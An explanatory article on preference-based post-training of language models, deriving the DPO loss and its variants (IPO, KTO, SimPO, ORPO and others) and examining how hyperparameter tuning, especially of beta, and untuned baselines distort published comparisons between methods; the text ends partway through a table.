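# Implementation details, hyperparameters and baseline tuning in language-model post-training research

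## What a post-training comparison consists of

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, over a very large body of text. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. In much post-training research, researchers propose a new method, train one model with it and another with an established method, and report the difference between the models' scores. For methods that learn from preferences, the established method is usually Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO is still in use. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert names Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 among the 2025 models that went through it, but thinks it leads to a good model rather than the best one.

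A difference in score may come from the new method or from anything else that differed between the two training runs, and each run has many settings.

### Supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability that the model gives to an example response $y$ to a prompt $x$. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities over the response tokens is the probability of the whole response, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. Since the product is tiny, researchers work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. The SFT loss for one example is $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$.

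That loss does not penalize bad responses. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on only the preferred responses in a dialogue dataset, and the probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses rose together. A preference pair supplies the missing contrast between better and worse responses. It consists of one prompt and two responses, and people or another language model mark one response as chosen ($y_w$, the "winner") and the other as rejected ($y_l$).

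The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It first trains a reward model, which gives each response a score $r(x,y)$. This training assumes the Bradley–Terry choice model, under which the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximize the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model, which is normally the SFT checkpoint. The penalty is beta times the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

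### The DPO loss, term by term

Rafailov and colleagues removed both the reward model and the reinforcement learning with a piece of algebra. The penalized objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which is too expensive to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. With the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, the loss for one pair is

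$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big)$$

Here $\rho_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ is the log-ratio of the chosen response, and $\rho_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected one. A log-ratio is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The difference $\rho_w - \rho_l$ is the margin. Beta scales the margin, $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability that the chosen response is preferred, and $-\log$ turns that probability into a loss. At the first step the trained and reference models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If the log-probability of the chosen response then rises by 4 nats (units of natural logarithm) and that of the rejected one falls by 6, the margin is 10, and with a beta of 0.1 the loss is $-\log\sigma(1)$,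 about 0.31.

The loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. As Lambert points out, it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, provided the rejected one's likelihood drops faster.

Each gradient step raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, weighting each pair by $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta \times \text{margin})$. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order get a large weight, and pairs it already separates well get almost none. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important because, without it, a simpler baseline that still raised one probability and lowered the other produced summaries that degenerated into one repeated word.

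This weight also explains the effect of beta. Once beta times the margin reaches 4, the sigmoid factor is below 2% and the pair has little further influence. That happens at a margin of 40 nats when beta is 0.1 and at 8 nats when beta is 0.5. A larger beta therefore keeps the model closer to the reference.

The learning rate sets the size of each weight update, whichever loss is used. A rate that is too low leaves the model close to where it started at the end of training, while one that is too high can damage abilities that the preference data doesn't cover. Preference training uses much smaller rates than SFT. Rafailov and colleagues used $10^{-6}$ by default, with a beta of 0.1 (0.5 for summarization). In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) ran SFT at $2\times10^{-5}$, then searched rates from $3\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ for preference training. The learning rate and beta interact, so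 searching over one while holding the other fixed can miss the best configuration.

### The variants

A DPO variant changes the loss but keeps most of the procedure. In the losses, $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are still the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, $n_w$ and $n_l$ are the responses' lengths in tokens, $m_w$ and $m_l$ are their average log-probabilities per token under $\pi_\theta$, and $p = e^{m}$. The ranges combine the values that Meng and colleagues searched with those from *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024).

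| Method | Loss for one pair | Change from DPO | Usual range of beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\rho_w - \beta\rho_l)$ | – | 0.01–0.5 |
| IPO | $\left(\rho_w - \rho_l - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$ | Aims at a fixed margin | $\tau$ in its place: 0.01–1.0 |
| KTO | $-\lambda_w\,\sigma(\beta\rho_w - z) - \lambda_l\,\sigma(z - \beta\rho_l)$ | Judges each response separately against a reference point $z$ | 0.01–0.1 |
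| Length-normalized DPO | $-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{n_w}\rho_w - \frac{\beta}{n_l}\rho_l\right)$ | Divides each log-ratio by the response's length | 1.0–3.5 |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta m_w - \beta m_l - \gamma)$ | Uses average log-probabilities, has no reference model, adds a margin $\gamma$ | 1.0–2.5, with $\gamma$ 0.3–1.6 |
| ORPO | $-m_w - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$ | Adds a preference term to the SFT loss, has no reference model | None; $\lambda$ 0.1–2.0 |

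IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) is meant to reduce overfitting. The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, without limit, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives this lack of regularization as a reason for IPO, because DPO may drive a model towards giving one fixed answer. IPO's squared loss instead targets a margin of $1/(2\tau)$, which is 5 nats at a $\tau$ of 0.1. This target is relative to the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, a small margin will not reverse the order, even at zero loss.

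SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) addresses a mismatch between how DPO trains a model and how that model generates answers. DPO trains on log-ratios to a reference model, which is not used during generation. Meng and colleagues found that almost half of the training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly still had a higher average log-probability on the rejected response. SimPO trains on average log-probability directly. Length-normalized DPO keeps the reference model and takes only the division by length from SimPO. Ahrabian and colleagues describe it as close to SimPO with a separate margin for each pair, set by the reference model.

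KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) trains on single responses, each marked desirable or undesirable, rather than on pairs. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based the method on a psychological theory of how people value gains and losses. In the loss, $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ weight the desirable and undesirable responses, and $z$ is beta times the model's current KL divergence from the reference. Meng and colleagues print a plus where the second term needs a minus, and minimizing that version would make rejected responses more likely.

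ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) combines SFT and preference training in one stage. Its weight $\lambda$ balances the two loss terms; Hong and colleagues used 0.1, 0.2 or 0.25 depending on the model. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that some code calls this weight "beta", though its role differs from that of beta in DPO. They and Lambert also write IPO's $\tau$ as beta.

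### The same beta in a summed and a length-normalized loss

DPO sums log-ratios over tokens, while SimPO and length-normalized DPO use averages. If both responses in a pair have 200 tokens, and training has raised each chosen token's log-probability by 0.05 and lowered each rejected token's by the same amount, the margin is 20 when summed and 0.1 when averaged. At a beta of 0.1, DPO gives the chosen response a win probability of $\sigma(2)$, or 88%, and length-normalized DPO gives it $\sigma(0.01)$, barely above 50%. Length-normalized DPO would need a beta of 20 to match DPO's loss on this pair.

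For two responses of equal length, the beta for length-normalized log-probabilities equals the beta for summed log-probabilities times the number of tokens. A length-normalized beta of 2.0 at 200 tokens therefore corresponds to 0.01 in ordinary DPO, at the low end of the usual range. When the responses differ in length, no single conversion exists, because dividing by length also changes how much each response counts. Copying a beta of 2.0 from a SimPO configuration into ordinary DPO produces a model that hardly moves from the reference, while using an ordinary DPO beta in a length-normalized loss makes that loss almost flat.

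### How papers score the results

Most comparisons of chat ability report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a language-model judge prefers the trained model's answer to a fixed comparison model's answer. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and comparison model. It gives a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects for the advantage that longer answers have. Arena-Hard has 500 harder, mostly technical prompts. GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers against those of an older GPT-4, with no correction for length in the version that Meng and colleagues used. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics word problems and is scored by accuracy, the percentage of final answers that are correct. Some papers also report MT-Bench, which grades answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10, but Meng and colleagues found it too coarse to separate methods.

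Whether a training method appears to improve a model can depend on the benchmark. When Meng and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B model with DPO, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.4% to 15.1%, but its GSM8K accuracy fell from 28.1% to 21.8%.

### What a paper fixes besides its loss

A post-training comparison begins with a starting checkpoint, which can matter more than the loss. Meng and colleagues started from two versions of Llama 3 8B, one that had gone through SFT on a public dataset and Meta's own instruction-tuned release. Before any preference training, these scored 6.2% and 26.0% respectively on AlpacaEval 2. The comparison also includes the preference data, which can differ in who wrote the responses. For the instruction-tuned models, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from the starting model and used a scoring model to pick the best and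 the worst. The chat template, the fixed text and special tokens that mark who is speaking, has to match between training and testing. The training code is also part of the comparison, because it has default settings and sometimes bugs.

Besides the learning rate, the optimizer settings include batch size, number of passes over the data, warm-up and the optimizer itself. The original KTO runs used RMSProp, for instance, while Meng and colleagues used Adam for every method. Researchers may update all the weights or only a small added set (an adapter, most often LoRA). The random seed fixes the order of the data. A comparison also involves decoding, the rule for picking tokens when the finished model answers. On AlpacaEval 2, Meng and colleagues sampled at a temperature (degree of randomness) of 0.7, 0.5 or 0.9, depending on the model. For one Llama 3 model they chose the temperature by a search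 with DPO and then used it for all methods, so any advantage from that choice would have gone to DPO, the baseline.

### The untuned baseline

An untuned baseline is an older method that researchers run at default or copied settings while tuning their new method. Ahrabian and colleagues describe this as common practice, and Meng and colleagues suspect that it has weakened the baselines in earlier work.

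Unequal tuning can produce a gain by itself, as an invented example shows. Suppose a new method and DPO are equally good, and each has a mean win rate of 20% across configurations, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Researchers test 20 random configurations of the new method and report the best, but test only one for DPO. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the new method scores about 23.7% and DPO about 20%. The paper reports a gain of 3.7 points, and its numbers are all correct even though neither method is better. The new method comes out ahead 20 times in 21, since the single DPO run is equally likely to hold any rank among the 21. With five trials for DPO the expected gap shrinks to 1.4 points, and with 20 it is zero. The example treats DPO's configuration as a random draw, but a copied one may do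 better than average if it comes from a similar model and dataset, and much worse if it does not.

DPO is especially likely to be under-tuned as a baseline, because Rafailov and colleagues presented it as needing little tuning. They barely tuned beta in their own summarization experiment, and noted that DPO might do better than their results showed. In the ORPO paper, Hong and colleagues followed published recipes for their DPO baseline, training for one epoch of SFT and three of DPO. On Llama 2 7B, the resulting model's outputs were too poor to evaluate. Hong and colleagues took this as support for ORPO, but a bad configuration would explain it equally well.

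Even when both methods are tuned, one may get a larger tuning budget. Meng and colleagues searched three values of $\beta$ for DPO, and two of $\beta$ and six of $\gamma$ for SimPO, with four learning rates for each method. If they ran the full grids, they tried 12 configurations for DPO and 48 for SimPO. Under the invented spread above, the larger grid would give SimPO an advantage of about 1.2 points.

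The problem predates DPO. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic et al., 2018) compared variants of generative adversarial networks, image generators trained to fool a second network, and found that most could reach similar scores with enough hyperparameter search and random restarts. Gorbatovski and colleagues report a similar result for DPO's variants, whose advantages often disappeared when every method was tuned with the same search.

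## DPO variants compared with tuned baselines

In 2024, Meng and colleagues reported that SimPO outperformed DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard. They had tuned their DPO baseline, so the usual objection that the baseline was poorly tuned does not directly apply. But later comparisons with wider hyperparameter searches found smaller differences between the two methods, and DPO performed better on some tasks.

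### SimPO's reported lead

Each headline figure is the largest of four gaps on its benchmark, and the two figures come from different models. Meng and colleagues made two of the four starting models by fine-tuning base models on UltraChat, a public set of conversations. The other two were instruction-tuned models released by their developers. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates.

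| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | SimPO | Gap | Arena-Hard: DPO | SimPO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, UltraChat SFT | 15.1 | 21.5 | 6.4 | 10.4 | 16.6 | 6.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 5.3 | 16.3 | 21.0 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, UltraChat SFT | 18.2 | 22.0 | 3.8 | 15.9 | 23.4 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 4.4 | 32.6 | 33.8 | 1.2 |

SimPO had no such lead in mathematics. It scored well below DPO on GSM8K in two of the four settings (31.5% against 38.7%, and 35.3% against 40.3%) and within a point of DPO in the other two.

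For the DPO baseline, Meng and colleagues searched betas of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and the same four learning rates as for SimPO. They had already chosen a batch size of 128 and a single epoch for every method, based on preliminary runs. The later revision of the paper, which has appendices dated July and September 2024, keeps the original preprint's DPO scores in all four settings.

In the revision, Meng and colleagues did repeat the Llama 3 Instruct comparison with a stronger reward model choosing the preference pairs. Both methods improved, with length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 reaching 48.2% for DPO and 53.7% for SimPO. They concluded that better data makes the differences between algorithms less pronounced. Their results support this only for the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate, where a gap of 2.6 points disappeared and both methods reached 47.5%. The length-controlled gap grew from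 4.4 to 5.5 points, and the gap on Arena-Hard stayed at just over one point. SimPO's settings had also changed considerably. Its beta was now 10, although the original search had covered only 2.0 and 2.5.

The DPO search is limited because it tried no beta below 0.01. In the Mistral setting that produced the 6.4-point gap, Meng and colleagues found that a smaller beta can raise the AlpacaEval 2 score. They suggested that when the reference model is weak, keeping the trained model close to it may not help. If so, the best beta for DPO could be below 0.01.

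### Eight methods under one search

Gorbatovski and colleagues did search lower values. They fine-tuned three base models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) on UltraChat and then trained them on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs. Meng and colleagues had used the same two datasets for their UltraChat SFT models. Gorbatovski and colleagues also ran experiments on summarization with the 3B model and on mathematics with Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B. The experiments took about 651 A100 GPU-days in total.

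Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, meaning the loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. APO-Zero (Anchored Preference Optimization), NCA (Noise Contrastive Alignment), Cal-DPO (Calibrated DPO) and ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning) are pointwise, with separate terms that push the chosen score up and the rejected score down. KTO's loss also has separate terms, but they did not test it.

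Each method got at least six values of beta in a range suited to its loss, such as 0.001 to 0.1 for DPO, and 0.05 to 5.0 for SimPO on the Llama models. The plan was to combine every beta with four learning rates, from $3\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$, but the search budgets were unequal. On Llama 8B, SimPO got one learning rate and a fixed ratio of gamma to beta, for a total of seven configurations, while DPO, the older method, got three learning rates and six betas, for a total of 18.

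Gorbatovski and colleagues also changed ORPO and ASFT from their published forms. They applied only the preference term of each loss, after a separate SFT stage, and added a beta that the original methods lack. On Llama 8B, tuning this beta instead of leaving it at 1 raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 points for ASFT. Anyone who cites these results as evidence about ORPO should mention these changes.

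The table gives the best score of each method. The AlpacaEval 2 columns are length-controlled win rates, and the mathematics columns average six benchmarks.

| Method | Type | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Maths, Qwen 7B | Maths, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
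| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO (modified) | Pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

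Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that, after tuning, all methods perform similarly to DPO or worse, which is generous to DPO. DPO leads on the 3B model and in mathematics, though at 14B its lead over ORPO is negligible. On Llama 8B it scores lowest of the four pairwise methods, 1.4 points behind ORPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.5 points behind SimPO on Arena-Hard. These gaps are small given the uncertainty in the scores, which is about 0.8 points for each AlpacaEval 2 score. On Arena-Hard, the 95% intervals for DPO (17.1 to 20.8) and SimPO (19.6 to 23.4) overlap. It is therefore fair to call the methods similar on Llama 8B, but those results don't suggest that DPO is the best of the four.

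ORPO's first place on AlpacaEval 2 also depends on one configuration. Its three best configurations average 25.7%, lower than DPO's (26.2%), SimPO's (27.0%) and IPO's (27.1%). ORPO's second and third configurations therefore average about 24.4%, almost four points below its best. Each method's best score is the highest from a search on AlpacaEval 2 itself, so all the best scores are somewhat inflated, and ORPO's probably more than most because it is so far above its next two.

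Tuned pairwise methods can still perform differently. On Mistral 7B, SimPO scored 22.3% on Arena-Hard and IPO scored 15.9%, with well-separated intervals. The same two models ranked in the opposite order on AlpacaEval 2, where IPO scored 24.5% and SimPO 23.1%, so a paper that reported only one of these benchmarks could have favored either method, depending on which it chose.

The Mistral results can also be compared with those of Meng and colleagues, who used the same base model and datasets. SimPO's length-controlled win rate was similar in the two studies, at 21.5% in Meng and colleagues' and 23.1% in the later one. DPO's rose from 15.1% to more than 22%, so the gap narrowed mainly because DPO improved. The best beta for DPO in the later study was 0.005, half the lowest value Meng and colleagues tried, and on Llama 8B it was 0.003. The studies also differed in other details, including the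 SFT learning rate, maximum length and decoding temperature, so beta may not account for the whole change. But much of the original 6.4-point gap likely arose because the earlier search did not include low enough values of beta.

On both Llama models trained on UltraFeedback, DPO's best learning rate was $10^{-6}$, the highest that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried, so even the wider search may have missed a better, higher rate.

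On mathematics, SimPO finished 1.3 points behind DPO at both Qwen model sizes, even though Gorbatovski and colleagues searched its hyperparameters more thoroughly. They tried eleven betas and several ratios of gamma to beta for SimPO, compared with six betas for DPO. Search effort alone therefore does not explain SimPO's ranking. Its best beta was 20, the top of its range, so a wider search might have narrowed the difference. On the current results, which method ranks higher depends on the task.

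### Pairwise and pointwise losses

The results differed most clearly between pairwise and pointwise losses. On Llama 8B, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on both benchmarks, by an average of 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, this one gives the largest difference, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. The separation was also complete on Mistral 7B, but on the 3B model the AlpacaEval 2 difference was only half a point.

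Pairwise and pointwise methods can each score a response either by its log-ratio to a reference model or by its odds. ORPO and ASFT both use odds, but on Llama 8B ORPO, which is pairwise, finished 7.4 points ahead of ASFT, which is pointwise. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this further by putting the score from AlphaPO, another recent variant, into both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. On Qwen 14B the pairwise version averaged 31.6% in mathematics and the pointwise version 29.2%. At 7B they were almost level.

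Cal-DPO is not purely pointwise, because its loss also contains a pairwise term. Its two squared terms pull the chosen log-ratio towards $1/(2\beta)$ and the rejected one towards $-1/(2\beta)$. At Cal-DPO's best beta on Llama 8B, 0.0003, those targets are about +1,667 and −1,667 nats, so the squared terms dominate and the method behaves like a pointwise one.

Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the advantage of pairwise losses by what happens when every score for a prompt moves by the same amount. Write $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. A pairwise loss is a function of $s_w - s_l$, so adding a constant to both scores leaves it unchanged. Training gets no reward for moving them together. In a pointwise loss the two terms react separately. ASFT's preference loss is

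$$-\log\sigma(s_w) - \log\sigma(-s_l)$$

and if both scores rise by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the loss changes by about $\varepsilon\,(\sigma(s_w) + \sigma(s_l) - 1)$. Suppose the chosen response has a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1. The order is already right, but the bracket equals $0.95 + 0.73 - 1 = 0.68$, so training can reduce the loss by lowering both scores together, which does nothing for the ranking.

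Some prompts have a higher average score across responses than others. On this account, pointwise losses use part of the model's capacity to remove those differences, while pairwise losses leave that capacity for correcting pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Gorbatovski and colleagues expect this to matter only when a task is moderately difficult for the model. On an easy task the model has enough capacity for both, and on a very hard task it has too little to remove the differences at all.

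An experiment compared pairwise and pointwise losses on small artificial networks with one to eight hidden units, averaging 1,000 runs for each design. When the data contained differences between prompts, the two types performed about equally in the smallest and largest networks, and pairwise losses did better in the sizes between. Without such differences, the two types achieved identical accuracy at every size.

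The toy result supports the mechanism, but nobody has an independent way to tell which real tasks count as intermediate. UltraFeedback does for a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, while in mathematics the gap appears only at 14 billion. Gorbatovski and colleagues assigned the labels after seeing where the gaps were. They also limit the conclusion to fixed preference pairs, and leave open whether it applies to training in which the model keeps generating new responses. Even without the explanation, the empirical finding is useful for choosing a baseline, because beating other pointwise methods does not show that a new pointwise method can match the stronger group.

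### Sensitivity to settings and length normalization

Comparing methods at their best settings doesn't show how hard those settings are to find. In a study that used about 86,000 GPU-hours, Ahrabian and colleagues also found that the methods they tuned reached similar peak performance, but that DPO's performance dropped more sharply away from its best settings.

Researchers who test DPO with a single copied configuration will therefore often underestimate it, and by more than they would underestimate a less sensitive method. But lower sensitivity is a real advantage for a user who can do only a few runs, even if both methods would score equally after a long search. A paper can fairly claim that advantage for a new method if it shows the scores across the search and does not present the difference as a higher best score.

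The choice of loss mattered in an ablation for Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024. Of the methods tested, which included ordinary DPO and SimPO, only length-normalized DPO improved on the starting checkpoint.

Meng and colleagues had found a similar benefit from length normalization, but only on some data. In the Mistral 7B setting with UltraChat SFT, it raised DPO's AlpacaEval 2 score from 15.1% to 21.0%, compared with 21.5% for SimPO. With Mistral 7B Instruct, it lowered DPO's score from 26.8% to 21.7%. They note that the first dataset had a strong length bias, while the chosen and rejected responses in the second were of similar length. The drop may also come partly from beta, which needs a different range once the loss divides by length.

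In SimPO's own ablation, removing length normalization lowered the score in the first Mistral setting from 21.5% to 11.9%, below ordinary DPO. Removing the target margin gamma lowered it to 16.8%. A new method that includes length normalization should therefore be compared with both ordinary and length-normalized DPO. Otherwise the comparison cannot show whether a gain comes from the new idea or from length normalization, which DPO can also use.

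### Twenty variants at fixed settings

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) covers more DPO variants than Gorbatovski and colleagues did but, unlike them, runs each at only one setting. Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct with 20 losses and five seeds per loss (100 runs) and measured accuracy on GSM8K. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K training problems. All the losses shared one codebase, so differences between implementations could not be mistaken for differences between methods.

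DPO averaged 49.8%. Eleven variants averaged higher and eight lower. The best were ORPO (53.9%) and DPOP (53.6%), but neither lead over DPO was significant at the threshold Li set to allow for 19 comparisons. With five seeds, only a large difference could have been. Only SimPO, which came last at 38.2%, differed significantly from DPO.

Li infers that the loss function accounts for about one point and that researchers should put their effort elsewhere. But the averages span almost 16 points, and ORPO's 4.1-point lead over DPO is larger than many gains reported in papers. Missing a strict threshold leaves a lead uncertain but does not show that it is zero.

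SimPO's last place looks like strong evidence against the method until one checks its settings. The only SimPO configuration that Li prints has a beta of 0.1 and a gamma of 0.5. It appears in the settings for a separate comparison of eight algorithms, but SimPO scored 38.7% there at the same model size, so the 20-variant comparison very probably used it too. Meng and colleagues recommend a beta of 2.0 to 2.5 and a gamma of 0.5 to 1.5. The gamma of 0.5 is within their range, but the beta is 20 times too small, and this also changes what gamma does. SimPO's loss applies $-\log\sigma$ to

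$$\beta(m_w - m_l) - \gamma = \beta\left(m_w - m_l - \frac{\gamma}{\beta}\right)$$

where $m_w$ and $m_l$ are again the average log-probabilities per token. The ratio $\gamma/\beta$ is thus the target for the difference between them, in nats per token. A target of $t$ nats asks the model to make the typical token of the chosen response $e^t$ times as probable as that of the rejected one.

| Setting | Beta | Gamma | Target (nats per token) | Probability ratio |
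|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, Mistral 7B Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Meng and colleagues, Llama 3 8B Instruct, stronger reward model | 10 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 1.3 |
| Meng and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, UltraChat SFT | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| Meng and colleagues, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Meng and colleagues, Mistral 7B, UltraChat SFT | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
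| Li, Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.00 | 148 |

No sensible model can reach a target of 5 nats. Average log-probabilities cannot exceed zero, so even if the model gave every token in the chosen response a probability of 1, the typical token in the rejected response would need a probability below 0.7%. That is implausibly low because the rejected responses are attempts at the same problems, written by the same model, and share much of their wording with the chosen ones.

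With the small beta, training also puts almost as much weight on pairs that the model already separates well as on pairs that it gets wrong. SimPO weights each pair by $\sigma(\gamma - \beta(m_w - m_l))$, apart from a constant factor. With a beta of 2.0 and a gamma of 1.0, this weight falls from 0.73 to 0.27 as $m_w - m_l$ grows from 0 to 1 nat per token. In Li's configuration, it falls only from 0.62 to 0.60. Rafailov and colleagues saw summaries degenerate when they trained with a loss that had no such weighting.

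SimPO's last place is therefore also the result of an untuned method, but this time the newer method was the untuned one. In mathematics with Qwen 2.5 7B, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the best beta was 0.1 for DPO and 20 for SimPO. Li gave both methods a beta of 0.1, which in that setting would be the best value for DPO but one two-hundredth of the best value for SimPO. With tuned settings, SimPO still trailed DPO on GSM8K, by 4.0 points at 7B and 1.5 points at 14B. SimPO may well be the weaker method for this kind of problem, but the 11.5-point deficit doesn't reliably measure how much weaker it is.

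In the eight-algorithm comparison, Li also trained models of other sizes, and at 7B the order reversed, with SimPO first at 85.8% and DPO behind it at 83.9%. The printed beta and gamma are the same for every size, so an extreme target margin evidently does not ruin every run. Some of the difference comes from answer format, because the benchmark counted only answers written in the expected form. Li found that SimPO's 7B model was unusually reliable at using that form, while a stricter format left 3.9 points of the SFT model's correct answers uncounted.

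Answer format also distorts the comparison between model sizes. The untrained 3B model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% when the scorer accepted other formats. Much of the jump to 75.8% at 7B, which Li attributes to scale, therefore comes from how the models format their answers. The differences between methods hardly extended beyond GSM8K, the benchmark they had trained for. At 1.5B, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, where SimPO came second.

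### Default settings or tuning for each method

Li defends using published defaults on three grounds. Practitioners usually run a method with its defaults, so a comparison at defaults reflects the results they would get. Tuning 20 variants separately would multiply the number of runs. Li also thinks tuning alone is unlikely to overturn the finding that none of the variants significantly beat DPO.

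The first argument is sound for a limited question. Someone who plans to copy a configuration and train once needs to know how well that configuration works, which a fully tuned comparison does not measure. But the study does not show even this for SimPO, because the beta it prints is not the published default. Published defaults are also specific to the model and data on which they were found. Meng and colleagues observed that the best learning rate differs between methods and that the learning rate greatly affects the scores, whereas Li used $10^{-6}$ throughout. Using the same learning rate for every loss favours those that work well at that rate.

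Most research groups could afford to tune each DPO variant at 1.5 billion parameters, although not at 70 billion. Li's whole study took about 240 runs and 235 GPU-hours, at an estimated price of $705. Searching 12 configurations for each of the 20 variants, with one seed each, would take another 240 runs and roughly double the cost, assuming the same average cost per run. The best configurations would then need fresh runs with several seeds.

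On the third argument, the gains from tuning are about as large as the differences between methods. In experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues on a different benchmark, adding and tuning a beta raised ORPO's score by 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3. In Li's table, ORPO already led DPO by 4.1 points without any tuning. A comparison at fixed settings cannot show whether tuning would widen that lead or close it by helping DPO more.

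In another large comparison, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (2025), Spangher and colleagues at Google ran 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs, varying the hyperparameters, tasks and rewards. Li objects that they used a single model scale and so could not have seen rankings change with size. In *Insights into Alignment* (2025), Saeidi and colleagues compared DPO variants at a fixed beta and, as Li notes, did not repeat runs with different seeds.

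Li recommends ordinary DPO to practitioners in general, and SimPO for models of 7 billion parameters or more trained with LoRA. The DPO recommendation is reasonable for someone who will not tune, since none of the alternatives was reliably better at its fixed setting. The SimPO recommendation rests on a two-point lead at one model size, from effectively a single run, because a bug made runs with different seeds identical. Before adopting SimPO, a practitioner should at least compare it with DPO on the intended model, using a SimPO beta of 2.0 or more and several DPO betas, including some below 0.01.

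## Choosing the starting checkpoint and the source of the responses

Two papers can both report results for "Llama 8B with DPO" but start from different checkpoints. One may use Meta's base model after a short round of SFT on public conversations, and the other Llama 8B Instruct, Meta's finished chat model. The reference model is normally the starting checkpoint, so the two runs also compute their log-ratios against different models.

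The SimPO experiments include both kinds of run. Meng and colleagues call them "Base" and "Instruct", and more than the checkpoint changes between them.

| | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint and reference model | Base model after SFT on UltraChat | The developer's finished chat model |
| Prompts | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback |
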